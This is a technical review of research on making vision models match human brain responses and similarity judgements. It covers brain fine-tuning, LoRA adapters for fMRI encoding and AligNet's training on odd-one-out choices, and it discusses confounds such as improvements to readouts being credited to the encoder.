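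Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6–51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50% whatever people chose, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches any given answer. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the rest. In simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%, far above what any of the four scored with real participants.

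Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a better estimate of the general gap between such classifiers and people, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better were not significantly closer to people.

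These classifiers were not trained on brain data, so the result is not direct evidence of how brain-guided networks categorise images. But it does mean that greater robustness is not evidence that a network has acquired human concepts. Shao and colleagues could test their own networks on the same kind of pictures to see whether guidance by TO brings the networks' classifications closer to people's than guidance by V1 does.

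Robust networks seem to share some features with the brain that ordinary alignment scores miss. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version. The two predicted responses in monkey inferior temporal cortex almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to design images that should raise or lower neural activity by set amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. *Parametric control along encoding axes* (2025) reports an average correlation between intended and measured activity of 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one, over five recording channels. The weak correlation that Hoak and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect the limits of standard alignment scores.

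## Brain fine-tuning across many models and datasets

Most of the experiments so far tuned one or two kinds of network to one set of recordings, so an effect could be specific to AlexNet or the Natural Scenes Dataset. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) scored more than 600 pre-trained vision models against eight datasets, then fine-tuned five models on brain data. Fine-tuning usually improved the match with the brain, but for a small vision transformer the average gain was only about 1%.

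| Dataset | Recording | Subjects | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreemanZiemba | Electrodes in V1 and V2 | Monkeys | 135 |
| MajajHong | Electrodes in V4 and inferior temporal cortex | 2 monkeys | 3,200 |
| TVSD | Electrodes in V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex | 2 monkeys | 22,248 |
| THINGS-fMRI | fMRI | 3 people | 8,640 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | fMRI | 8 people | 70,000 |
| THINGS-MEG | MEG | 4 people | 22,248 |
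| THINGS-EEG1 | EEG | 10 people | 22,248 |
| THINGS-EEG2 | EEG | 10 people | 16,740 |

The first two datasets were too small for fine-tuning, so the team used them only for testing.

### How the score works

The brain alignment score depends on both a network and a map from one of its layers to the recorded responses. For each brain region, Gokce and colleagues used the training pictures to find the layer that predicted the region best. They fitted a ridge regression from that layer to every voxel, electrode or sensor, and correlated its predictions with the recorded responses to held-out pictures. They then divided the average correlation by the highest correlation the noise allows, so a correlation of 0.30 with a limit of 0.60 gives a score of 0.50.

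Scores rose with more pre-training data, larger models and more computing power, but levelled off on every dataset. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data. If ordinary pre-training has stopped helping, brain data might still help.

### Updating only the backbone

Fine-tuning begins with the ridge maps. The team fitted one map W for each person and region, froze it, and then updated the backbone f to reduce

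0.1 × classification loss + 100 × brain loss

The classification loss comes from batches of 512 labelled ImageNet photographs. The brain loss comes from alternating batches of 256 pictures with recorded responses. For one picture x it is

Σ (1/p) ‖y − W f(x)‖²

where the sum runs over people and regions, y is the real response and p is the number of voxels or electrodes. (The full version also adds a constant to each prediction.) The two losses are on different scales, so the weights of 0.1 and 100 do not show which one matters more.

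Because W and the recordings are fixed, training can reduce the brain loss only by changing the backbone. In brain-in-the-loop supervision, training could also change the fMRI encoder to match the image encoder more closely.

### Small gains that partly carry over

The alignment score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 for ViT-S, the small vision transformer, and from 0.539 to 0.547 for ViT-L, a large one. The medium-sized ViT-B gained less than either, so the gain does not grow steadily with size.

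These averages cover six fine-tuning datasets and eight test datasets, so 42 of the 48 combinations test a network on a dataset it was not tuned on. For ViT-S, the gain was 0.0112 on the tuning dataset, 0.0058 on other datasets with the same recording method and 0.0049 on datasets with a different method. A little under half of the gain carried over between recording methods, such as human fMRI and monkey electrodes.

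Some of this transfer may occur because the pictures are similar, since TVSD and the four datasets with THINGS in their names all draw on the same picture collection. MajajHong is a cleaner test because it uses computer-rendered objects on random backgrounds and the team never tuned on it. Its average score rose from 0.714 when the networks trained on 1% of the brain data to 0.724 when they trained on all of it, the largest increase of any test dataset.

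Gokce and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of which tuning datasets helped most. One ranks the two fMRI datasets first, followed by THINGS-MEG. The other ranks THINGS-MEG and THINGS-fMRI first and describes the gain from the Natural Scenes Dataset as moderate. In both accounts, THINGS-EEG1, the noisiest dataset, helped little or did slight harm. With every other dataset, alignment kept rising as the team added brain data, with no clear sign of levelling off. Adding more people from the Natural Scenes Dataset also helped, but mainly on that dataset.

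Gokce and colleagues found that later visual regions were better training targets than early ones, although tuning AlexNet to single regions had improved predictions more in early areas. The two results are compatible because the AlexNet study tested each network on the region it was tuned to, whereas Gokce and colleagues averaged over all regions and datasets. They suggest that later regions contain more abstract information that transfers better, and that a loss applied to a late layer shapes the final features more directly.

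The type of network also mattered. The convolutional networks ConvNeXt-S and ResNet-50 gained little and sometimes got worse. A null result with an older convolutional network may therefore be weak evidence of how a vision transformer would respond.

Shuffling the responses among pictures before fine-tuning lowered alignment, including on datasets not used for tuning. This is good evidence that correctly matched recordings matter. But shuffled targets can damage a network, so the gap between real and shuffled data may exaggerate the benefit of real data. Comparing with the original network is more conservative, although a network given 20 extra epochs of ImageNet training without brain data would be an even better baseline. Alignment can rise without brain data, as when ten epochs of adversarial training improved a ResNet-152's overall score.

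Fine-tuning also has to be gentle. With a learning rate 50 times higher and 100 epochs instead of 20, ViT-S became 0.16 *worse* at predicting held-out responses from its own tuning dataset.

### The cost in accuracy

ViT-S's ImageNet accuracy fell 1.4 points after fine-tuning, from 78.3% to 76.9%. It fell with each of the six tuning datasets, and the other four networks also lost accuracy. The best AlexNet tuned to a single brain region lost 2.2 points. Keeping the ImageNet training loss during fine-tuning may have limited ViT-S's drop.

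This drop in accuracy occurs even though accuracy and alignment rise together during pre-training. Among ImageNet-trained models with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation between the two was 0.67. The starting point probably explains the difference. An untrained network has no useful features, so learning to recognise objects improves both accuracy and alignment. A pre-trained network is already close to a good solution for ImageNet, so changes made for another purpose will often reduce its accuracy.

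The results do not show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A different balance of losses might keep the accuracy, and some of the drop could come simply from resuming training. The comparison with extra ImageNet training and no brain data would also help test that second possibility.

### Why a better map can look like a better encoder

More brain data can improve the encoder, but it can also improve the map from the encoder to the voxels. Suppose an encoder outputs d independent features, and a voxel's response is a weighted sum of them plus noise. An ordinary regression fitted to n pictures gets the weights slightly wrong. On new pictures, its predictions correlate with the noise-free response at roughly

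1 / √(1 + v · d / (n − d − 1))

where v is the noise variance divided by the signal variance. Take v = 4 and d = 100. With 1,100 pictures the correlation is 0.85, and with 4,100 it is 0.95. The encoder is identical in both cases and already contained everything needed to predict the voxel.

Suppose there are again 1,100 pictures, but fine-tuning concentrates the relevant information in 25 features and drops the other 75. The correlation rises to 0.96, although the encoder has learned nothing new about the pictures.

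Gokce and colleagues scored the original and tuned backbones with the same kind of map, so their gain of 0.006 comes from the backbone. The gain could still come from features that are easier for the map to use, rather than from features that contain more information.

Changing only the map had a larger effect than fine-tuning. The team replaced ridge regression with a small attention module that learns which parts of the encoder's output to use. Everyone in a dataset shared this module, but each person had a separate final layer. With the encoder frozen, the average score over six datasets rose from 0.516 to 0.527. The score for the Natural Scenes Dataset rose from 0.693 to 0.724, while the score for THINGS-MEG fell from 0.453 to 0.414. Researchers who changed the map and the encoder together could easily credit the encoder with an improvement that came from the map.

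Adding data to fit the map produced the largest gains in the study. The scores roughly follow

S(F) = E − A · F^(−α)

where F is the number of pictures with responses, E is the limit, and A and α are fitted constants. For THINGS-fMRI, THINGS-MEG and both EEG datasets, the fitted limit is a perfect score of 1. That limit has little practical meaning when α is small. For THINGS-EEG1, α is about 0.05, so halving the remaining gap would take about a million times as much data.

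Encoders with equal scores can also differ in which parts of the brain's response they predict. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) splits the responses of V1 to V4 in the Natural Scenes Dataset into patterns across voxels that recur when people see the same picture again. Some pre-trained networks and untrained ones with random weights predicted the responses about equally well overall, but captured different patterns. A change in the overall score after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to tell which patterns the encoder predicts better.

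### Small adapters for very large models

Much larger gains are possible with other models and recordings. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted nine models that process video, sound and text, with 4.7 to 104 billion parameters. They used fMRI responses, averaged within 1,000 regions covering the cortex, from four people who watched films and the television series *Friends*. They trained on the first five seasons and some films, made design choices using season 6, and kept season 7 and a separate set of films for the final tests.

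The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix M and adds a product of two thin matrices:

M + BA

Training every weight in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix means adjusting a million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain only 32,000. This limits how much a small amount of brain data can change a large model.

LoRA improved all nine models. With a linear readout (the map to the brain regions), the average correlation rose by 0.032 to 0.066. These are raw correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the noise-corrected scores of Gokce and colleagues. The table gives the season 6 results for Qwen3-Omni, the model that Ying and colleagues studied most closely. The three rows ranked in the same order in the final tests.

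| Backbone | Linear readout | Cross-attention readout |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.291 | 0.312 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.323 | 0.330 |
| LoRA | 0.326 | 0.331 |

LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning while training 61 million parameters, including the readout, instead of 20 billion. In the vision study by Gokce and colleagues, however, LoRA gave ViT-S about 70% of the average gain from full fine-tuning.

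In the frozen row, the cross-attention readout alone added 0.021, mainly because it could draw on about 3,200 vectors from the model instead of 894. With this readout, the gain from LoRA fell from 0.036 to 0.019, so nearly half of the apparent improvement to the model was unnecessary once the readout could use more of what the model already computed.

After training, Ying and colleagues recalculated the linear readout exactly, which raised the score by 0.006. Adapters of rank 32 had seemed better than those of rank 16 before this step, but afterwards the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Most of the apparent improvement in the encoder had come from a readout that happened to be closer to its optimum.

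Still, the adapters learned something from the brain data. The team trained an adapter on fMRI recordings shifted by at least seven hours of scan time, so that each response was paired with the wrong scene, and then refitted the readout on correctly matched data. This adapter's predictions were worse than those of a matched control without an adapter, by 0.073. Most of what the adapters learned was not specific to one brain, since adapters trained on three people kept 97% of their benefit for the fourth when the team refitted only the readout.

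The benefit also carried over to 20 people who had watched a feature film in a different laboratory. With the original readout, LoRA raised prediction accuracy from 43.5% to 54.6% of the noise ceiling. Refitting the readout for each person increased the gain from 11 to 15 percentage points, but mostly because the frozen model's predictions got worse. Ying and colleagues interpret the larger gain as a sign that the adapted features are easier to read, not that adaptation had a larger effect.

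On *Friends*, LoRA's gain was 10.7 points of the noise ceiling, about ten times ViT-S's gain on the dataset used to tune it. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to one cause. Ying and colleagues had about 59 hours of training recordings per person, trained the readout together with the adapter, and did not require the model to keep classifying ImageNet photographs. Their scores measure only brain prediction, not whether the models became better or worse at anything else.

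### Comparing these gains with those on broad groups

Brain-in-the-loop supervision improved CLIP's sorting of new categories into broad groups by 10 to 15%. This gain can't be compared directly with ViT-S's 0.006 gain in correlation with brain responses, because the two measures have different units and respond to different changes in an encoder.

Suppose training halves the background part of an embedding, as in the earlier example of the owl and the swan. A one-shot classifier can then pick a different group. But a regression onto voxels can double its weights for the background part and make the same predictions as before, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. Training could therefore change one-shot accuracy greatly while leaving the alignment score almost the same.

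The small alignment gains therefore do not contradict the large gains on broad groups, but they make it less likely that the large gains came from much new information from the brain. When Gokce and colleagues trained a whole backbone on correctly matched responses, it became only slightly better at predicting the brain. Chen and colleagues probably left the backbone frozen and also used category labels, so rearranged features are a simpler explanation for most of their improvement.

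A model's match with behaviour can also improve without a better match with brain responses. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) found that larger models kept getting closer to human and monkey behaviour after their match with neural recordings had levelled off. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) tuned models of the brain to people's similarity judgements. The models then matched those judgements better, but their voxel predictions became noticeably worse for some participants.

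Comparing the two kinds of encoder directly would require running both tests on each. Researchers could run the one-shot task on ViT-S before and after brain fine-tuning, and measure how well the encoders from brain-in-the-loop supervision predict the voxels of people whose scans were not used in training. If ViT-S barely improved at grouping owls with swans, the labels and the added perceptron would become the leading explanation for CLIP's gain.

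## Training on human similarity judgements instead of brain responses

An image encoder can acquire a more human-like geometry without brain scans. AligNet, a method developed mainly at Google DeepMind, learns from people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. It made encoders agree with people much more often and helped them classify new pictures. The team also ran a type of control that brain-in-the-loop supervision lacks, and found that most of the improvement in classifying pictures from a few examples did not come from the human data.

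### From odd-one-out choices to a retrained encoder

The judgements are the 4.7 million in THINGS, the database behind Chen and colleagues' odd-one-out test. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used them in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a large encoder trained on images and text, as a teacher. They kept it frozen and fitted a linear map that rearranges its embeddings to match people's choices. A penalty keeps the map close to a plain rescaling, so that pictures that were near neighbours mostly stay that way.
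2. The teacher embedded about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, which the team sorted into clusters. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to calculate how similar each pair was.
3. Other encoders, the students, learned to reproduce the teacher's similarities. This step updates the student's whole network, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their starting values.

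For each triplet, the similarities S of the three pairs become probabilities:

p(pair) = exp(S(pair)/τ) / Σ exp(S/τ)

where the sum runs over the three pairs and τ is a scaling constant. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, the loss is

Σ p log(p/q)

which is zero when the two agree. Take an owl in snow, a swan and a snowmobile in snow, with τ = 1 and invented similarities. The student gives the two birds a similarity of 1, the owl and the snowmobile 2, and the swan and the snowmobile 0. Its probability that the birds belong together is only 24%. The teacher's similarities are 3, 1 and 0, which puts that probability at 84%. The loss is 0.81, and the student can reduce it by moving the owl towards the swan and away from the snowmobile.

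The teacher turned out to be necessary. In their preprint of the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) also tuned two students directly on the THINGS judgements. One-shot accuracy on ImageNet nearly always fell below that of the original encoder, and even agreement with the THINGS judgements was lower than with AligNet. With only 1,854 pictures, the students overfitted. A small linear map is less prone to overfitting, and the teacher can then label any number of new photographs. The predicted fMRI responses in Shao and colleagues' robustness experiment served the same purpose.

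### Agreement with people

The preprint compares AligNet with two simpler treatments. One fits a linear map to the judgements directly on the frozen student. The other repeats steps 2 and 3 with the original teacher, which was not trained on the judgements. The table shows how often each encoder picked the same odd one out of three THINGS images as a person did. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 66.7%.

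| Encoder | Original | Linear map only | Original teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 34.9% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 60.5% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP-base | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

For DINOv2 and SigLIP, the linear map alone produces nearly all the improvement in predicting people's choices. The map cannot add information about a picture, so these encoders must already have contained most of the information they needed, in a form that the raw similarities did not reflect. This makes it more plausible that the small perceptron in brain-in-the-loop supervision could reorganise CLIP so noticeably while the backbone stayed frozen. The ImageNet classifier, however, improved much less with a linear map than with retraining.

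These percentages are not directly comparable with the odd-one-out result in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, because AligNet's teacher had learned from judgements about the same 1,854 objects and the two teams may have tested different triplets.

A fairer test of AligNet uses Levels, a dataset with new pictures and new people. For it, 473 people judged triplets of ImageNet photographs. Each triplet showed three broadly different things, three things from one category, or two from one category and one from another. Five people saw each triplet, and the majority choice counted as correct.

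| | Broadly different | Same category | Two and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet classifier, before | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet classifier, after | 67.7% | 60.0% | 94.0% |
| DINOv2, before | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| DINOv2, after | 68.6% | 62.2% | 93.5% |

The largest gains are in comparing broadly different things, where Chen and colleagues had also found encoders weakest. The original classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet, lizards were closer to other animals.

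A model can score above the level of agreement between people without understanding the pictures better than people do. That level is how often one person matched the majority of the other four, and one person's choices include lapses and odd preferences. A model can exceed it by always giving the typical answer.

Training also made the encoders more uncertain on the triplets that people found hard. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between an encoder's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The training never used response times, so this is good evidence that the encoders learned more than which answer people usually choose.

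### How much of the generalisation came from people

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested one-shot classification with four encoders on ten sets of pictures, including birds, flowers and scenes. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases after training on human similarity judgements. On a set of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. DINOv2 had gained least from brain-in-the-loop supervision, but the tests are too different to say which method suits it better.

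AligNet also improved every encoder on BREEDS, a group of tests in which the subtypes within a category differ between training and testing. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

But the poodles are new only to the final classifier. BREEDS is built from ImageNet, and AligNet's training had already used ImageNet photographs from all 1,000 categories, with similarities from a strong teacher model. This is a weaker test of unseen categories than Chen and colleagues' test, which at least kept the 50 test categories out of the alignment training.

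The version with the original teacher, which separates the effect of the judgements from that of the teacher, gave most of the one-shot improvement by itself. AligNet did better than this version in 80 of 110 combinations of encoder and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. The choice of triplets mattered more. Random triplets gave consistently and substantially worse results, while triplets chosen using ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those chosen by cluster.

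So the human judgements were essential for agreeing with people but contributed little to one-shot accuracy. Comparing only with the original encoders, as Chen and colleagues did, would have made the whole gain seem to come from the judgements. But the result does not carry over directly to brain-in-the-loop supervision, because SigLIP provides much richer information than 150 category labels.

The human judgements may have mattered more on BREEDS. Some students beat the teacher on one of its four tests, which Muttenthaler and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that the judgements helped. But a student can sometimes beat its teacher for other reasons, such as learning from many averaged comparisons. BREEDS scores for the original-teacher version would be better evidence.

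AligNet also has limits. SigLIP became slightly worse on corrupted photographs and on drawings and sculptures of objects. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger encoder, usually improved on the one-shot tests but stayed the same or got worse on the tests with unusual images.

### Cost, volume and noise

Individual similarity judgements are cheap to collect. Each person who completed the Levels experiment received £7.70, plus a £0.77 bonus, for judging 330 triplets in about 45 minutes. This works out to about 2.6 pence per judgement. At that rate, the 4.7 million THINGS judgements would cost about £120,000, though the actual pay may have been different. Collecting the training responses in DIR took more than 13 hours of picture viewing per person, not counting breaks and the scans that locate each brain area, and an hour in a scanner costs far more than an hour of online work.

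The judgements also cover many more pairs of objects. DIR's 150 training categories form 11,175 pairs, while the 1,854 THINGS objects form 1.7 million. Each judgement involves three pairs, so a typical pair appears in about eight judgements. Individual judgements can be imprecise because the teacher's map only has to fit the overall pattern.

Similarity judgements and fMRI responses are both noisy, but their noise levels are hard to compare. People often disagree about the odd one out, and most of the variation in a voxel's response to a single showing of an image is noise. Researchers can directly combine judgements from thousands of people, but not voxel responses, because voxels do not correspond between brains.

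Pooling judgements also has a drawback, because a geometry averaged over 12,340 people may not describe any one of them. Judgements depend on context as well. Someone comparing a banana, a lemon and a taxi could go by colour or by kind. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for such context.

### A closer match to the FFA and PPA without human data

Training can also bring an encoder closer to the brain without using human similarity judgements or brain scans. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) used meta-learning, which trains a network to pick up new tasks quickly. They reasoned that people's representations have to support tasks nobody can predict. For example, an apple may matter to a painter for its colour and to a hungry person as food.

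The team made 7,251 training tasks by splitting CLIP's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as small animals or fabric items. In each task, a small network receives 120 pictures one at a time. For each picture, it predicts whether the hidden feature is present, and how strongly, and then receives the right answer. Each picture first passes through a frozen encoder (SigLIP 2, DINOv3, CLIP or MAE, which is trained to fill in missing parts of images) and a trainable linear map. After training, the team kept only the encoder and the linear map.

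The mapped embeddings predicted three people's fMRI responses better than the original embeddings did. This held for the FFA, PPA and LOC, and for four other areas that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. In V1 to V4, predictions were below chance with and without the map, so the experiment provides no evidence about early vision.

A control network trained on the same tasks had a separate output for each one, so it never had to infer which task it was doing. Its embeddings predicted every higher area less well, for all four encoders. The content of the tasks mattered less. Training on tasks built from textures and object parts, or from CLIP's raw activity, did not consistently give worse brain predictions than training on tasks built from concepts.

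The training described as using "no human data" still depended on it indirectly, because CLIP's features supplied the tasks and CLIP learned from captions that people wrote. The significance tests compare scanning sessions within each of the three people, so they show that the gain was repeatable in those people but not how much it would vary in others.

A linear map adds no information, so the improvement must come from making some features easier for the regression to use, as in the earlier example of edges and greenness. The brain alignment score for the FFA or PPA can therefore rise without brain data or new information about the pictures.

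### Where brain and behaviour part ways

If brain responses and similarity judgements contained the same information, the cheaper source would be enough. In *Shifting Attention to You*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned CLIP on each. They trained the behavioural version to predict each picture's position on 66 dimensions, such as "metallic" and "wood-related", derived from THINGS judgements. They trained the brain version to match RDMs from three people's MEG recordings, which follow brain activity over time.

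On 48 objects left out of training, the original CLIP's RDM correlated at 0.32 with people's judgements. The behavioural version reached 0.78, and the MEG version peaked at 0.65, about 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. As one would expect, training on judgements predicted judgements better than training on MEG data did. The 0.65 probably overstates what MEG contributed, because this version kept the text encoder that had already been trained on behavioural data.

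Training CLIP on human similarity judgements also improved its match to MEG recordings, including three sets from other people looking at other pictures. The match was closest 300 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which is late enough for the meaning of an object to matter. The improvement suggests that similarity judgements and brain activity have a good deal in common.

Brain responses and similarity judgements look much less alike within one person. In *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, posted in October 2026, Chong and colleagues used 100 pictures that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen in the scanner and later arranged on a screen by similarity. The correlation between the similarities in a person's fMRI responses and those in their own arrangement averaged 0.146. It averaged 0.198 when an encoding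 model's predicted responses replaced the measured ones, perhaps because the predictions contain less noise.

Noise in the arrangements must also lower the correlation. If an ideal repeat of each measurement would correlate 0.4 with the original (an invented figure), then 0.146 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.37. The team also pooled 19 visual regions, including early ones that respond to edges, which a person has little reason to use when sorting photographs by content.

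People with similar brain responses did not tend to make similar judgements (correlation −0.19, not significant). Eight people are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

The team then tuned each person's encoding model towards that person's judgements. Since 100 pictures were too few to train on, they followed AligNet's strategy by adapting DreamSim, a model of human similarity judgements, to each person and using the adapted model to label about 9,000 more pictures.

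| Encoding model | Correlation with the person's judgements | Change in voxel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | – |
| Tuned to people in general | 0.287 | −7.1% |
| Tuned to the individual | 0.377 | −9.2% |

The loss in voxel accuracy is only weak evidence that judgements and voxels carry different information. The original models had been trained to predict voxels, so training them further towards almost any other goal would probably reduce that accuracy. Tuning them to another person's judgements, or to shuffled ones, would show how much of the loss comes from the disagreement between brain and behaviour.

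The individually tuned encoding models predicted people's judgements better than the personalised DreamSim models used to tune them (0.377 against 0.314), which is more encouraging for brain data. Something in the encoding models must have helped, which could be the person's brain responses or just the visual features on which the models were built. Repeating the tuning with an encoding model fitted to somebody else's brain would distinguish the two.

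### What fMRI could still add

An odd-one-out choice gives one answer for the whole person, whereas fMRI can give a separate table of distances between images for each brain area. An encoder could therefore learn that two kitchens evoke similar responses in the PPA while the people standing in them evoke different responses in the FFA. Mulrooney and colleagues found that networks tuned to different regions developed different geometries, and there is no obvious way to produce this from a single table of judgements.

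A scan can also record a response from a person who cannot answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest using neural data for infants and for people who do not speak. Infants' movement makes fMRI difficult, and movement also causes problems for MEG and EEG. Even adults who can answer may not know what drives their behaviour, which may be why real scans predicted view completion so well in the study by Nishida and colleagues.

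Individual differences are another candidate. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 15 people's MEG recordings. On 18 new pictures, the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.66 with the differences between the people. Some of that correlation could come from lasting differences in recording quality, which a model would also learn.

THINGS has both judgements and fMRI responses for many of the same objects, so researchers could compare the two sources directly. They could fit one linear map on the SigLIP teacher to the judgements and another to the fMRI distances, label the same ImageNet triplets with each, and retrain the same student on each set of labels. The version with the original teacher would again be the control. They could then fit separate maps for the LOC, FFA and PPA to test whether regional detail, which only a scanner can provide, affects how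 the student classifies new pictures.
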